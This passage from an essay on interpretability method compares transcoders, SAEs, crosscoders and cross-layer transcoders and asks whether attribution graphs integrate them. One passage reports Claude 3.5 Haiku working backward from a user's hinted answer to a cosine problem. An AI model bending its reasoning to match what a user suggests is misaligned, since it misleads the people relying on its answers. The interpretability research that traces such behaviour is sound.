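Suppose that T1 fires when a sentence is about to name a recipient, T2 fires when a text has introduced two people, S1 stands for the name Bob, and S2 stands for first names in general. Putting all six entries in one list of causes would count the MLP's contribution twice. The SAE was trained on the stream after the MLP had added its output, so S1, S2 and the SAE error already include the MLP's 3.0. The six entries therefore add up to 8.0, although the stream contributes only 5.0.

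Subtracting 3.0 would correct the total but leave the two descriptions unconnected. It would not show, for example, whether S1 consists mainly of what T1 wrote or of something that was in the stream already. To find that out, one can use dot products like those that link transcoder features in different layers, a method that *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies to image models. If p is one part of the stream, then

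contribution of p by way of S1 = (e · p) × (d · u)

where e is the input direction of S1, d is its output direction, and u is the direction in the stream that raises the logit for "Bob". The SAE error gets whatever part of p's contribution no SAE feature accounts for. In the example, the calculation gives:

| | Stream before the MLP | T1 | T2 | Transcoder error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
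| S1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| S2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| SAE error | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.0 |

Each column shows where a contribution came from, and each row shows what it represents once it is in the stream. The bottom row contains the transcoder's original numbers and the right-hand column contains the SAE's, and both now add up to 5.0. The other entries are new. Nearly all of T1's effect goes through the Bob feature, and more than a third of the Bob feature was already present before this MLP.

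The table also gives a better account of what remains unexplained. Each dictionary has an error of 0.3, but the errors are mostly different. S1 captures 0.2 of what the transcoder missed, so only 0.1 is missing from both dictionaries, while 0.5 is missing from at least one. The 2.0 from the earlier stream is a different kind of gap, because S1 and S2 describe most of it but nothing here explains how it arose.

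Small error entries can be misleading, though. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, assigns each error a single number, its contribution to the target. A large error vector can have a contribution near zero if it is at right angles to the direction for "Bob", but later layers may still use it. Reporting the size of the error vector as well would be safer.

The table's rows and columns would agree for any two dictionaries, even if one had random directions and therefore large errors, because the SAE error is defined as whatever is left over. A balanced table rules out double counting, but it is not evidence that the features correspond to anything the network uses.

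A related worry about the entries is that the network contains no step that computes S1 from T1. It adds vectors, and S1 is a later description of the result. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) treats an SAE's encoder as only a tool for inferring activations, whereas a transcoder's encoder is part of a stand-in for the MLP. On that view, the 1.7 that links T1 to S1 depends partly on how this SAE reads the stream. Another reasonable way of dividing S1 among its inputs might give a different number.

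### Where the contributions stop adding

The table assumes, among other things, that the set of active features stays fixed, so no feature turns on or off. *DifFRACT* makes the same assumption when it treats the weights between features as constants.

Suppose a feature fires only if its input exceeds 1.0, and two earlier features supply 0.6 each. Together they produce an activation of 1.2, but either one alone produces nothing. Removing either therefore lowers the activation by the full 1.2, and adding the two losses gives 2.4, twice the actual activation. Listing 0.6 for each in a table hides the fact that both were necessary. The transcoders in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* keep only the 1,024 largest activations, so a feature there can also switch off without any change in its own inputs, because other activations have grown.

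The example also ignores biases, the learned constants that both dictionaries add when encoding and decoding. These constants don't belong to any of the four inputs, so a real table would need extra rows and columns for them. Dunefsky and colleagues similarly treat such constants as separate starting points when they trace a computation backward.

Finally, the example holds normalization and attention patterns fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that freezing them makes the direct effects between features exact, but that the results then omit how features influence where the model attends. Within these limits, a researcher can combine the two dictionaries by addition alone, so one of Mitchell's mechanical rules applies.

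Attention does not fit such a rule. Kamath and colleagues describe the score that determines how much a head attends from one token to another as a bilinear function of the stream at the two tokens, which means that it multiplies a quantity at one by a quantity at the other. If the quantities are 2 at the final token and 3 at the earlier "Bob", the score is 6. Setting either quantity to zero removes all 6, so the score can't be divided into a share for each. Kamath and colleagues therefore list pairs of features, one from each token, and give the contribution of each pair. An explanation of "Bob" that included attention would need entries for such pairs as well as the additive ones.

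Networks can also compensate for damage, so the effect of removing a part can differ from what the part contributed. Mitchell notes that in many biological systems another part takes over the role of a lost one, as happens in the brain after an injury. Kamath and colleagues had to alter the inputs to between 3 and 10 percent of a model's attention heads to change its answer on one prompt. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads had been compensating for the altered ones. So if a feature directly contributes 1.8 to the final logit, removing it will not necessarily lower that logit by 1.8.

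### A crosscoder feature at two layers

The same double counting can happen with crosscoders in another form. Suppose the MLP in the example belongs to layer 12, and a crosscoder has a feature C for the name Bob. C contributes 3.0 to the logit for "Bob" through its output direction at layer 11 and 4.0 through its direction at layer 12. The correct figure after layer 12 is 4.0. The stream after layer 12 is the stream after layer 11 plus whatever layer 12 added, so the 4.0 already includes most of the 3.0. Adding the two to get 7.0 would count that part twice, even though the directions differ and the crosscoder reconstructs both layers. The difference of 1.0 is a net change, because layer 12 may have removed some of the old signal and written more of its own.

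Adding C's 4.0 to the 4.1 from S1 would be wrong because both numbers describe the same stream. The same reason applied to the transcoder and the SAE.

A crosscoder feature's spread across layers is also weak evidence that it has several separate causes. According to *fmxcoders*, the output directions of standard crosscoder features have substantial length at many layers, but only one or two layers, on average, effectively drive each feature's activation. Counting a feature once for every layer where it has an output direction could therefore count one cause several times.

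Cross-layer transcoders differ in that their features write to the outputs of separate MLPs. The residual stream is a sum that includes each of these outputs as a separate term, so one feature's contributions can be added across layers. An intervention can still count an effect twice, however. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) consider a feature in layer 1 that writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original network, what the feature reconstructs in layer 3 may be a consequence of what it reconstructs in layer 2. If a researcher adds the feature's output to the stream at both layers, the network will produce that consequence itself and the researcher will add it a second time. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs once, in advance, and fixing them at those values up to a chosen layer.

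### A prediction that could fail

Suppose a researcher switches off T1. The researcher can predict from the transcoder alone that the direct contribution to "Bob" will fall from 5.0 to 3.2. The SAE has no entry for T1, so it can't be used to predict the effect. With the combined table, the researcher can also predict that S1 will fall from 4.1 to 2.4 and S2 from 0.6 to 0.5.

This prediction can hardly fail, although it looks like one that neither dictionary could make alone. Switching off T1 subtracts a known vector from the stream, and as long as the same features stay active, the effect on the SAE's reading is simple arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that in their own experiments, with attention patterns frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph. Experiments can really test only the knock-on effects, such as whether weakening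 feature A, which weakens B, also weakens C and finally the output.

A serious test would therefore have to go beyond the layer in the table. Suppose researchers have scaled S1 down on this prompt and found that an attention head in a later layer stops attending to "Bob" once S1 drops below 70 percent of its normal activation. According to the table, removing T1 leaves S1 at 59 percent, and removing T2 leaves it at 83 percent. The combined explanation predicts that the head will stop attending to "Bob" if T1 is removed but not if T2 is. Neither method could yield this prediction alone, because the SAE experiment did not involve T1 or T2 and the transcoder has no entry for S1.

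This prediction could easily be false. The head might respond to some other part of what T1 writes, perhaps one that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and then it might keep attending to "Bob" at 59 percent or stop at 83. Every total in the table would still be correct, but the researcher would have learned that S1 is not what the head reads.

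## The view that attribution graphs already integrate

The table that joined a transcoder to an SAE covered one MLP at one token. An attribution graph covers every MLP at every token of a prompt, and researchers have been able to build one since Ameisen and colleagues published their method in March 2025. If these graphs already meet the six requirements, nobody has to work out how to combine dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues do not claim this. They use the graphs to find hypotheses about a model's mechanisms, which they then test. The interpretation of their method as integration in Mitchell's sense comes from this reference.

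### One transcoder for all layers

The method starts from a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Like an ordinary transcoder feature, a CLT feature reads the residual stream where it enters the MLP of one layer. But it has a separate output direction for the MLP of that layer and for the MLP of every later layer. With xˡ for the stream that enters the MLP of layer l, and yˡ for what that MLP puts out:

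fˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ),  ŷˡ = Σₖ D(k→l) fᵏ, for all layers k up to and including l

loss = Σₗ ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢˡ‖ · fᵢˡ)

D(k→l) holds the directions in which layer k's features write to the MLP output of layer l, and ‖Dᵢˡ‖ is the combined length of all of one feature's output directions. The prediction for the tenth MLP is therefore a sum of contributions from the features in layers 1 to 10, and training adjusts these features together.

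The second term of the loss is a sparsity penalty. Tanh rises from zero and levels off at 1, so any strongly active feature adds about λ to the loss. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active features, and it puts less pressure on activations to shrink than the penalty in the earliest SAEs did.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active, and its error is still 21.7 percent.

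### Replacing the MLPs

A trained CLT can replace all of a model's MLPs. At each layer, the researcher computes the feature activations from the residual stream and overwrites the MLP's output with the CLT's prediction. The attention heads run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. Each layer receives slightly wrong input from earlier layers, so errors accumulate.

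The test of the replacement model used random passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the replacement model for the 18-layer network chose the same token in about 50 percent of cases. Separate transcoders for each layer did worse with the same total number of features. This test is harder than one on ordinary text, where many tokens are obvious. Even so, a replacement model that chooses a different token about half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular output.

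For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. It uses the CLT in place of the MLPs, but with two corrections:

- it takes the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model's run on the same prompt and holds them fixed;
- at every layer and token, it adds back the error, meaning the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction.

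All the activations and logits of the local replacement model match those of the original exactly. The match holds by construction, so it would hold even for a badly trained CLT, only with larger error terms. Ameisen and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee that the two models work in the same way.

### Nodes, edges and exact sums

The attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on its one prompt. It has four kinds of nodes:

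- the embedding (the initial vector) of each token in the prompt;
- each CLT feature that is active at a token;
- an error node for each layer and token;
- output nodes for the most likely next tokens, as many as it takes to cover 95 percent of the probability, up to ten.

An edge represents the direct effect of one node on a later one. For two features s and t, its weight is

A(s→t) = fₛ × w(s→t),  w(s→t) = Σₗ dₛˡ · Jˡeₜ

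where the sum runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t. Here dₛˡ is the direction in which s writes at layer l, and eₜ is the input direction of t. The matrix Jˡ covers every route between them through the residual stream and the attention heads. If both features are on the same token and no head is involved, Jˡ changes nothing, and the formula is the one for ordinary transcoders with several output directions added together. If a head at the last token attends to an earlier token with weight 0.6, the route through that head contributes 0.6 times whatever the head copies.

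The input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. This follows because the stream it reads is a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier attention heads and MLPs. In the local replacement model, each MLP output is itself a sum of what the active features write, plus the error. A head with a fixed attention pattern multiplies the streams it attends to by fixed matrices and adds the results, so its output splits into the same kinds of terms from lower layers. Repeating this step eventually leaves only embeddings, features and errors. The input direction of t turns each of these terms into a number, and a fixed normalization factor merely rescales them. So

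input to t = Σₛ A(s→t)

For an active feature, this sum is also the activation, because JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold unchanged.

This exactness is an advantage over earlier methods for tracing connections between SAE features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that researchers used to either remove each active feature in turn and rerun the model, which was slow, or estimate the effects from gradients, which was less accurate. With the nonlinear parts held fixed, one backward pass gives the exact direct effects of all earlier nodes on a chosen target.

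### From "Digital" to "DAG"

The main worked example of Ameisen and colleagues is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The organization is fictional, so the 18-layer model cannot have memorized its acronym, but it still assigns a probability of 0.992 to the continuation "DAG".

The graph begins at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", the words that supply the missing letters. Features for these words become active there, most of them in the first layer. Attention heads carry what these features write to the last token, the "N", where other features promote a particular letter in a particular position. Ameisen and colleagues label these "say D_", "say _A" and so on, and several are in layers 11 to 13. They feed into "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of the output. The word features also have direct edges to the output, which pass through attention heads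 but no other features. Another group of features responds to being inside an acronym that already starts with N. The word "National" has hardly any influence, perhaps because it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

The data behind the published graph show how the sum works for one of the "say DA_" features. It has 35 incoming edges after pruning. The absolute values of their weights add up to 1, so each can be read as a share:

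| Source | Share of the input |
|---|---|
| Four features for "Analytics" | 25% |
| Three features for "Digital" | 16% |
| Five error nodes at the last token | 14% |
| Three "say D_" features | 11% |
| Three features for "Group" | 2% |
| All others, mostly features for acronyms and for the letter N | 32% |

Most of this makes sense. The words that supply D and A contribute a lot, and the word that supplies G contributes very little. But only two features contribute more than the largest error node, which is at layer 12, and the graph doesn't show what that error represents.

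### Influence, pruning and grouping

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To reduce it, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much each node influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and divide by their total, which turns them into shares like those above. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them. With S for the matrix of shares, this is

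B = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

because S² contains the paths of two steps, S³ those of three, and so on. Pruning then keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and the edges that carry about 98 percent of what is left. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues say that they chose these thresholds by hand, to keep graphs readable without losing important paths.

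A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and many of them do nearly the same thing. For example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and capitalizations, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues put such features into one "supernode". They group features that respond to similar text or features that have similar connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They tried to automate the grouping with clustering, but found no automated method good enough for all their cases. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a later attempt that compares how features respond to a set of related prompts. That attempt followed several days of annotating printed activations by hand.

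### Testing the graph by intervention

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test the graph by changing features in the original model. In the acronym example, they set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its normal activation. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features that promote its letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features, as the graph implies.

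A second example tests whether two paths are separate. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from "plays" and "sport" that promotes sports in general and another from the name that promotes basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but affected the features of the other path less. If the name had worked mainly by activating the general sport features, suppressing its features should have weakened them much more.

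These tests are fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, and for each group they picked the range of layers where the change had the largest effect on the output. They also adjusted the strength of the change. Reversing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, but setting it to minus five times its normal activation had a clear effect. They point out that this group has only one feature, while "say D_" has six, and that it acts on the output indirectly. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the experiments confirm the direction of an effect better than its size. In broader measurements, the predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

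### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines both exactly, following Ameisen and colleagues. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that does not come from errors, averaged over the nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens and so never passes through an error.

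In a minimal case, the output gets 90 percent of its input from one feature and 10 percent from an error, and the feature gets 80 percent from a token and 20 percent from another error. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and the feature by its influence of 0.9:

(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.9) = 0.85

Completeness thus gives partial credit for each well-explained step, while the replacement score falls with every step that a path adds.

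Ameisen and colleagues compare the CLT with separate transcoders for each layer, both with 10 million features in total. On a single prompt about interviews with a patent examiner, the CLT's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for the separate transcoders' graph. The paper links these two graphs as representative. The average path lengths in the paper, 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the separate transcoders, come from another single prompt, an analogy about capital cities. The averages over the paper's 260 test prompts appear only in plots, though they also favor the CLT.

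If each node gets a share c of its input from sources other than errors, and paths are n steps long, the replacement score should be about cⁿ. This gives 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, for the CLT and 0.78^3.7, or 0.40, for the separate transcoders. Both are close to the reported scores, although this is only a rough check because it mixes two prompts. It suggests that the CLT explains each step only slightly better and scores higher mostly because it needs fewer steps. In the capital-city example, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represent Copenhagen, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. Whether the shorter path is a better explanation depends on whether those seven steps did anything more than pass the same information along.

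Other groups have reproduced the method. In a 2025 joint report by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than separate transcoders on GPT-2, even with similar numbers of parameters, but that separate transcoders were "not dramatically worse". On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", graphs for a small Gemma model had both a path through "Texas" features and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They also noted that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important paths.

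In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues released software for training CLTs and reported scores for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. In November, Zhuo and colleagues reported scores for a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over 100 prompts.

| Model | Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, one prompt | CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 18-layer model, one prompt | separate transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |
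| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | CLTs | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100 prompts | CLT | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the models and prompts differ and the linked graphs for the 18-layer model are pruned. Still, on the largest model, errors account for well over a third of the influence on the output, even though an average step is 90 percent complete. This CLT also leaves 27 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

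The average also depends on the choice of prompts. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the correct next token was rare, not too easy to predict, and absent from the prompt. The Alice-and-Bob prompt would have failed the last condition, because "Bob" appears in it. The average therefore leaves out the many cases in which a model copies a word from earlier in the text, where attention is likely to contribute much of the prediction.

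Pruning lowers the scores further if one counts the removed nodes as errors. For another invented acronym, "IASG", a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Pruning at the default setting left 55 nodes and reduced completeness to 0.70, and pruning to 27 nodes reduced it to 0.58. So a graph small enough for a person to follow explains noticeably less than the full graph.

Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoders were far better than the network's own neurons with small activations set to zero. But in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons, trained a linear correction on their output, and matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are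 close copies of single neurons. In the last third of the layers, these features made up at least 40 percent of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders they tested. This is mildly reassuring about those layers, because many of their nodes correspond to actual parts of the network. In early layers, the share was at most a third.

### Why this could count as integration

An attribution graph does well on most of the six requirements. It specifies one behavior to explain, the model's output on one prompt. Hanna and colleagues' software can also trace the difference between two logits, such as those for "Bob" and "Alice".

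All direct contributions to an output are measured in logits, whatever layer they come from. Influence is a less informative unit because it ignores signs. If a node has inputs of +3 and −1, its net input is 2, but their influence shares are 75 and 25 percent, as if both inputs had the same sign.

The graph also avoids the double counting that arose with the transcoder and the SAE, because each CLT feature stands for a separate contribution to the MLP outputs and none describes the stream as a whole. Adding up the influence of all the nodes can still count a path several times, because a path through three features counts toward the influence of each. Zhuo and colleagues show that the influence of the tokens and error nodes alone adds up to exactly 1.

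The graph itself shows what remains unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware, disguised by scrambled spelling and capitalization, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from, but it was obvious that the graph had not explained it.

The experiments on the acronym and on Michael Jordan at least partly meet the requirement to predict the effect of an intervention. The graph is weakest at showing interactions. It lists all the inputs to a feature, so a researcher can work out whether two of them were both needed to exceed the threshold, but it leaves out effects on the attention patterns.

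The method also has something in common with each of Mitchell's three kinds of integration. The sums are the clearest case of a mechanical rule. Ameisen and colleagues designed the setup so that contributions to a node add up, just as gravity and electromagnetism do for a charged particle. The main difference is that the rule for forces holds for every particle, whereas the weights of edges between tokens hold only for the attention patterns of one prompt.

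Joint training resembles local theoretical unification. Separate transcoders are partial models of single layers, which a researcher has to connect afterwards. A CLT models all the MLPs together, so what the features of one layer learn depends on what the others cover. Zhuo and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. They compared a CLT limited to 10 active features in each of the 36 layers with one that could distribute the same total of 360 freely. The second CLT used about 14 features in layer 16, which is hard to reconstruct, and fewer than one on average in the last layer, where features from earlier layers provide much of the reconstruction. Training each layer's transcoder separately could not have found this allocation. The second CLT's replacement score was 0.62, compared with 0.58 for the first.

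The work people do on a finished graph is closer to explanatory concrete integration. They decide which features belong together for the particular prompt, which paths matter and which intervention would test them. A grouping that suits the acronym might be useless for a prompt about digital cameras, where more than the first letter of "Digital" matters. Goodfire, an interpretability company that also replicated the method, describes finding structure with CLTs as only semi-autonomous. Mitchell's claim that such work follows no algorithm fits current practice, although better software might change that.

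An attribution graph integrates several methods, even though a CLT is a single dictionary. The graph's edges combine learned features with the copying done by the original attention heads. The CLT itself describes what the MLPs compute, as a transcoder does, and lets one feature serve many layers, as a crosscoder does. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) illustrates the benefit for image models. Replacing MLPs with a CLT or with separate transcoders gave very similar accuracy there, but only the CLT could divide a layer's output among contributions from each earlier layer.

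It also matters little that researchers train a CLT from scratch instead of assembling it from existing dictionaries, since the food-web model that Mitchell accepts as integration was newly written too. But that model included both of the influences that the older theories had described. A CLT is trained only to predict MLP outputs, so it may not retain everything an SAE would find in the residual stream or in the output of the attention heads.

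## The view that an attribution graph is one more partial model

In Mitchell's examples, such as the food-web model, scientists develop several models separately and integrate them later. An attribution graph, by contrast, comes from a single dictionary with a single training objective. It doesn't include findings from other people's studies of the same language model with an SAE or a crosscoder. From this application of Mitchell's view, which is again this reference's own, one could conclude that the graph is one more partial model alongside the SAE and the crosscoder.

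Some researchers who build attribution graphs seem to hold roughly this view. In a 2025 report, Lindsey and colleagues expect that understanding language models will take a "patchwork of conceptual models and tools", as in biology. Their list includes attribution graphs, SAEs, plain observation of behavior, and probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a network's activations contain some named property.

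In GPT-2, researchers can compare a graph with an earlier account of the same behavior. The model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this ability to neurons that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years, so the cutoff moves with the starting year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a CLT to the same task. By contrast, one of the CLT's most influential features promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it can promote 62 after a war that began in 90. Another contributes only if the starting year is between 6 and 14.

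Some of this difference may come from the choice of prompts, since Goodfire picked its features from the graph of one prompt, while the earlier study pooled many. But someone with only the graph would not have learned how the neurons behave.

Researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition do not seem to recover the helix. They instead contain lookup features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because training rewards them for preserving information but not shape.

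Ameisen and colleagues give a reason to think the lookup features are more than an artifact. The input to a feature or a neuron is a sum with one part from each number, so a feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. A network therefore cannot produce a general "the sum is 5" feature in one step and needs something like a lookup in between. The helix and the lookup features are probably both accurate descriptions, but the graph contains only one of them.

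A defender of the graphs can answer that every integrated explanation is partial, so an omission matters only if the question depends on what the graph omits. Many questions about addition, for example, don't depend on the helix. This seems right, but sometimes the main question about a prompt does depend on what the graph omits.

### Attention and suppressed features

An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. This gap hardly matters for some prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found many others for which it makes their graphs "essentially useless", including some multiple-choice questions.

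Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a less extreme case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and then multiply it by 5. The prompt added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The attribution graph traces the 0.8 back to the 4 in the hint and to the upcoming multiplication by 5, so it shows that the model worked backward from the user's answer. It does not show why the model attended to the hint at all, which is arguably the more important question for anyone worried about models that tell users what they want to hear.

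Researchers usually check a graph by intervening on the original network, but this is less helpful here because Ameisen and colleagues also froze the attention patterns in their interventions. If a feature matters mainly because it changes where a head attends, the graph will give it little influence, and an intervention with frozen attention will also show little effect. Changing the prompt avoids this problem because the model then runs normally. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. This confirms that the output depended on the suggestion, but it doesn't explain the attention patterns.

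A feature can also matter by staying inactive. In conversations, Haiku's "can't answer" features tend to be active by default, and features for familiar people or things suppress them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the conversation format contributes +3 to a "can't answer" feature and a familiar name contributes −4. The total is −1, so the feature is inactive and has no node. The graph therefore omits both contributions, although the −4 is part of the reason the model answers a question about Michael Jordan instead of declining.

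Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand, but they first have to guess which of tens of millions might be relevant. One idea is to look for features that would switch on if a single active feature were removed. The omission of inactive features only weakly supports the single-dictionary objection, because the CLT already contains them and a better way of building graphs might be enough to include them.

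### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can hide

The CLT's merging of repeated features is harder to correct. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the CLT merged a chain of Copenhagen features. The separate transcoders showed this chain, and also showed some Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. The CLT's graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the network itself works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to the network's mechanism.

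They also give reasons for merging near-copies. In a long chain of them, a researcher who misses one link can no longer trace the path back. Some of the copying may also serve only to keep information readable. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, and normalization then shrinks older information relative to new, so later layers have to amplify whatever must remain readable. Leaving out these repeats loses little, unlike leaving out the step from Copenhagen to Denmark, which produces the answer.

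Nobody knows for certain what the network does with Copenhagen. The researchers behind *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) avoided this difficulty by setting the weights of a tiny network by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and has to determine whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer makes the comparisons and the second combines them:

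e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1),  g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For instance, if a = 1 and b = −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. The output i is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features had become a lookup table, in which four features each activated on one of the inputs whose answer is yes and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The network itself cannot do this, and it fails if the connection between its layers is cut. Separate transcoders for each layer did recover the second step.

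The sparsity penalty helps explain the result. Giving an active feature another output direction adds little to the penalty, because the penalty depends on the combined length of all the feature's directions. One feature with four directions of length 1 has a combined length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, while four features with one such direction each have a total length of 4. Training therefore favors early features that write to many layers over new features in later layers, even when a later layer computes something new.

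The same work found signs of this in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features per token as later layers, whereas separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the most likely next token came from CLT features in the first two layers. With separate transcoders, the contribution built up steadily with depth. The nearly empty last layer in the CLT of Zhuo and colleagues may be efficient, or it may mean that early features have taken over some of that layer's computation.

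*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* grants that the evidence from real models is only suggestive. A lookup table is feasible for 16 inputs but may not be for ordinary text, which is more varied. A language model may also use lookup for some behaviors, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate steps shown by the separate transcoders would not exist in the model.

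Separate transcoders can learn features that don't match what the network computes. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained an ordinary transcoder on a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs independently. When one particular combination of inputs made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognized the whole combination, although the network treats it like any other. The Denmark chain could be an artifact too, so researchers can't assume that the dictionary showing more steps is the more accurate one.

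Olah thinks that this kind of problem arises because a transcoder models computation. An SAE describes only the activations, so one that reconstructs them well may be inconvenient, but it can't be wrong about how the network produced them. A transcoder can predict the right output through a computation that the network doesn't use. Olah adds that having to match the network's true state after every step limits how much the two computations can differ, just as two sorting algorithms that leave the same contents in memory after every operation are probably the same algorithm. This is less reassuring for CLTs, because the one trained on the hand-built network matched both layers and still skipped a step.

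### What error nodes do not register

Error nodes are meant to show where a graph is incomplete, and sometimes they do, as with the scrambled request for malware. Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised that the graph is incomplete there, because the prompt is unlike most of the text on which they trained the CLT.

In the hand-built network, however, the CLT's reconstruction is perfect, so a graph of it would have error nodes of zero and still leave out the second step. Error nodes measure only how far off the CLT's predictions of MLP outputs are. They don't capture effects on attention, the influence of suppressed features, or cases where the CLT reaches the correct output by a different route from the network's.

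They don't detect mistakes in people's labels either. Addition features are unusually easy to label, because researchers can check each one on every pair of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues still made numerous mistakes when they relied on examples of text alone. For example, they took a feature for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5. They expect worse confusion among dozens of features that all seem to concern refusing a request.

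### Features that are too specific

Many features in the graphs have labels such as "say basketball", which suggests that the feature is active whenever the model is about to produce that word. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, perhaps because each represents a particular kind of context for the word. Features in larger CLTs also tended to be more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature is inactive in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for American cities might exclude New York and Los Angeles.

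Feature splitting makes attribution graphs harder to compare, though it does not make any single graph false. Two prompts that the network handles in the same way may have no features in common. The usual remedy is to group features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

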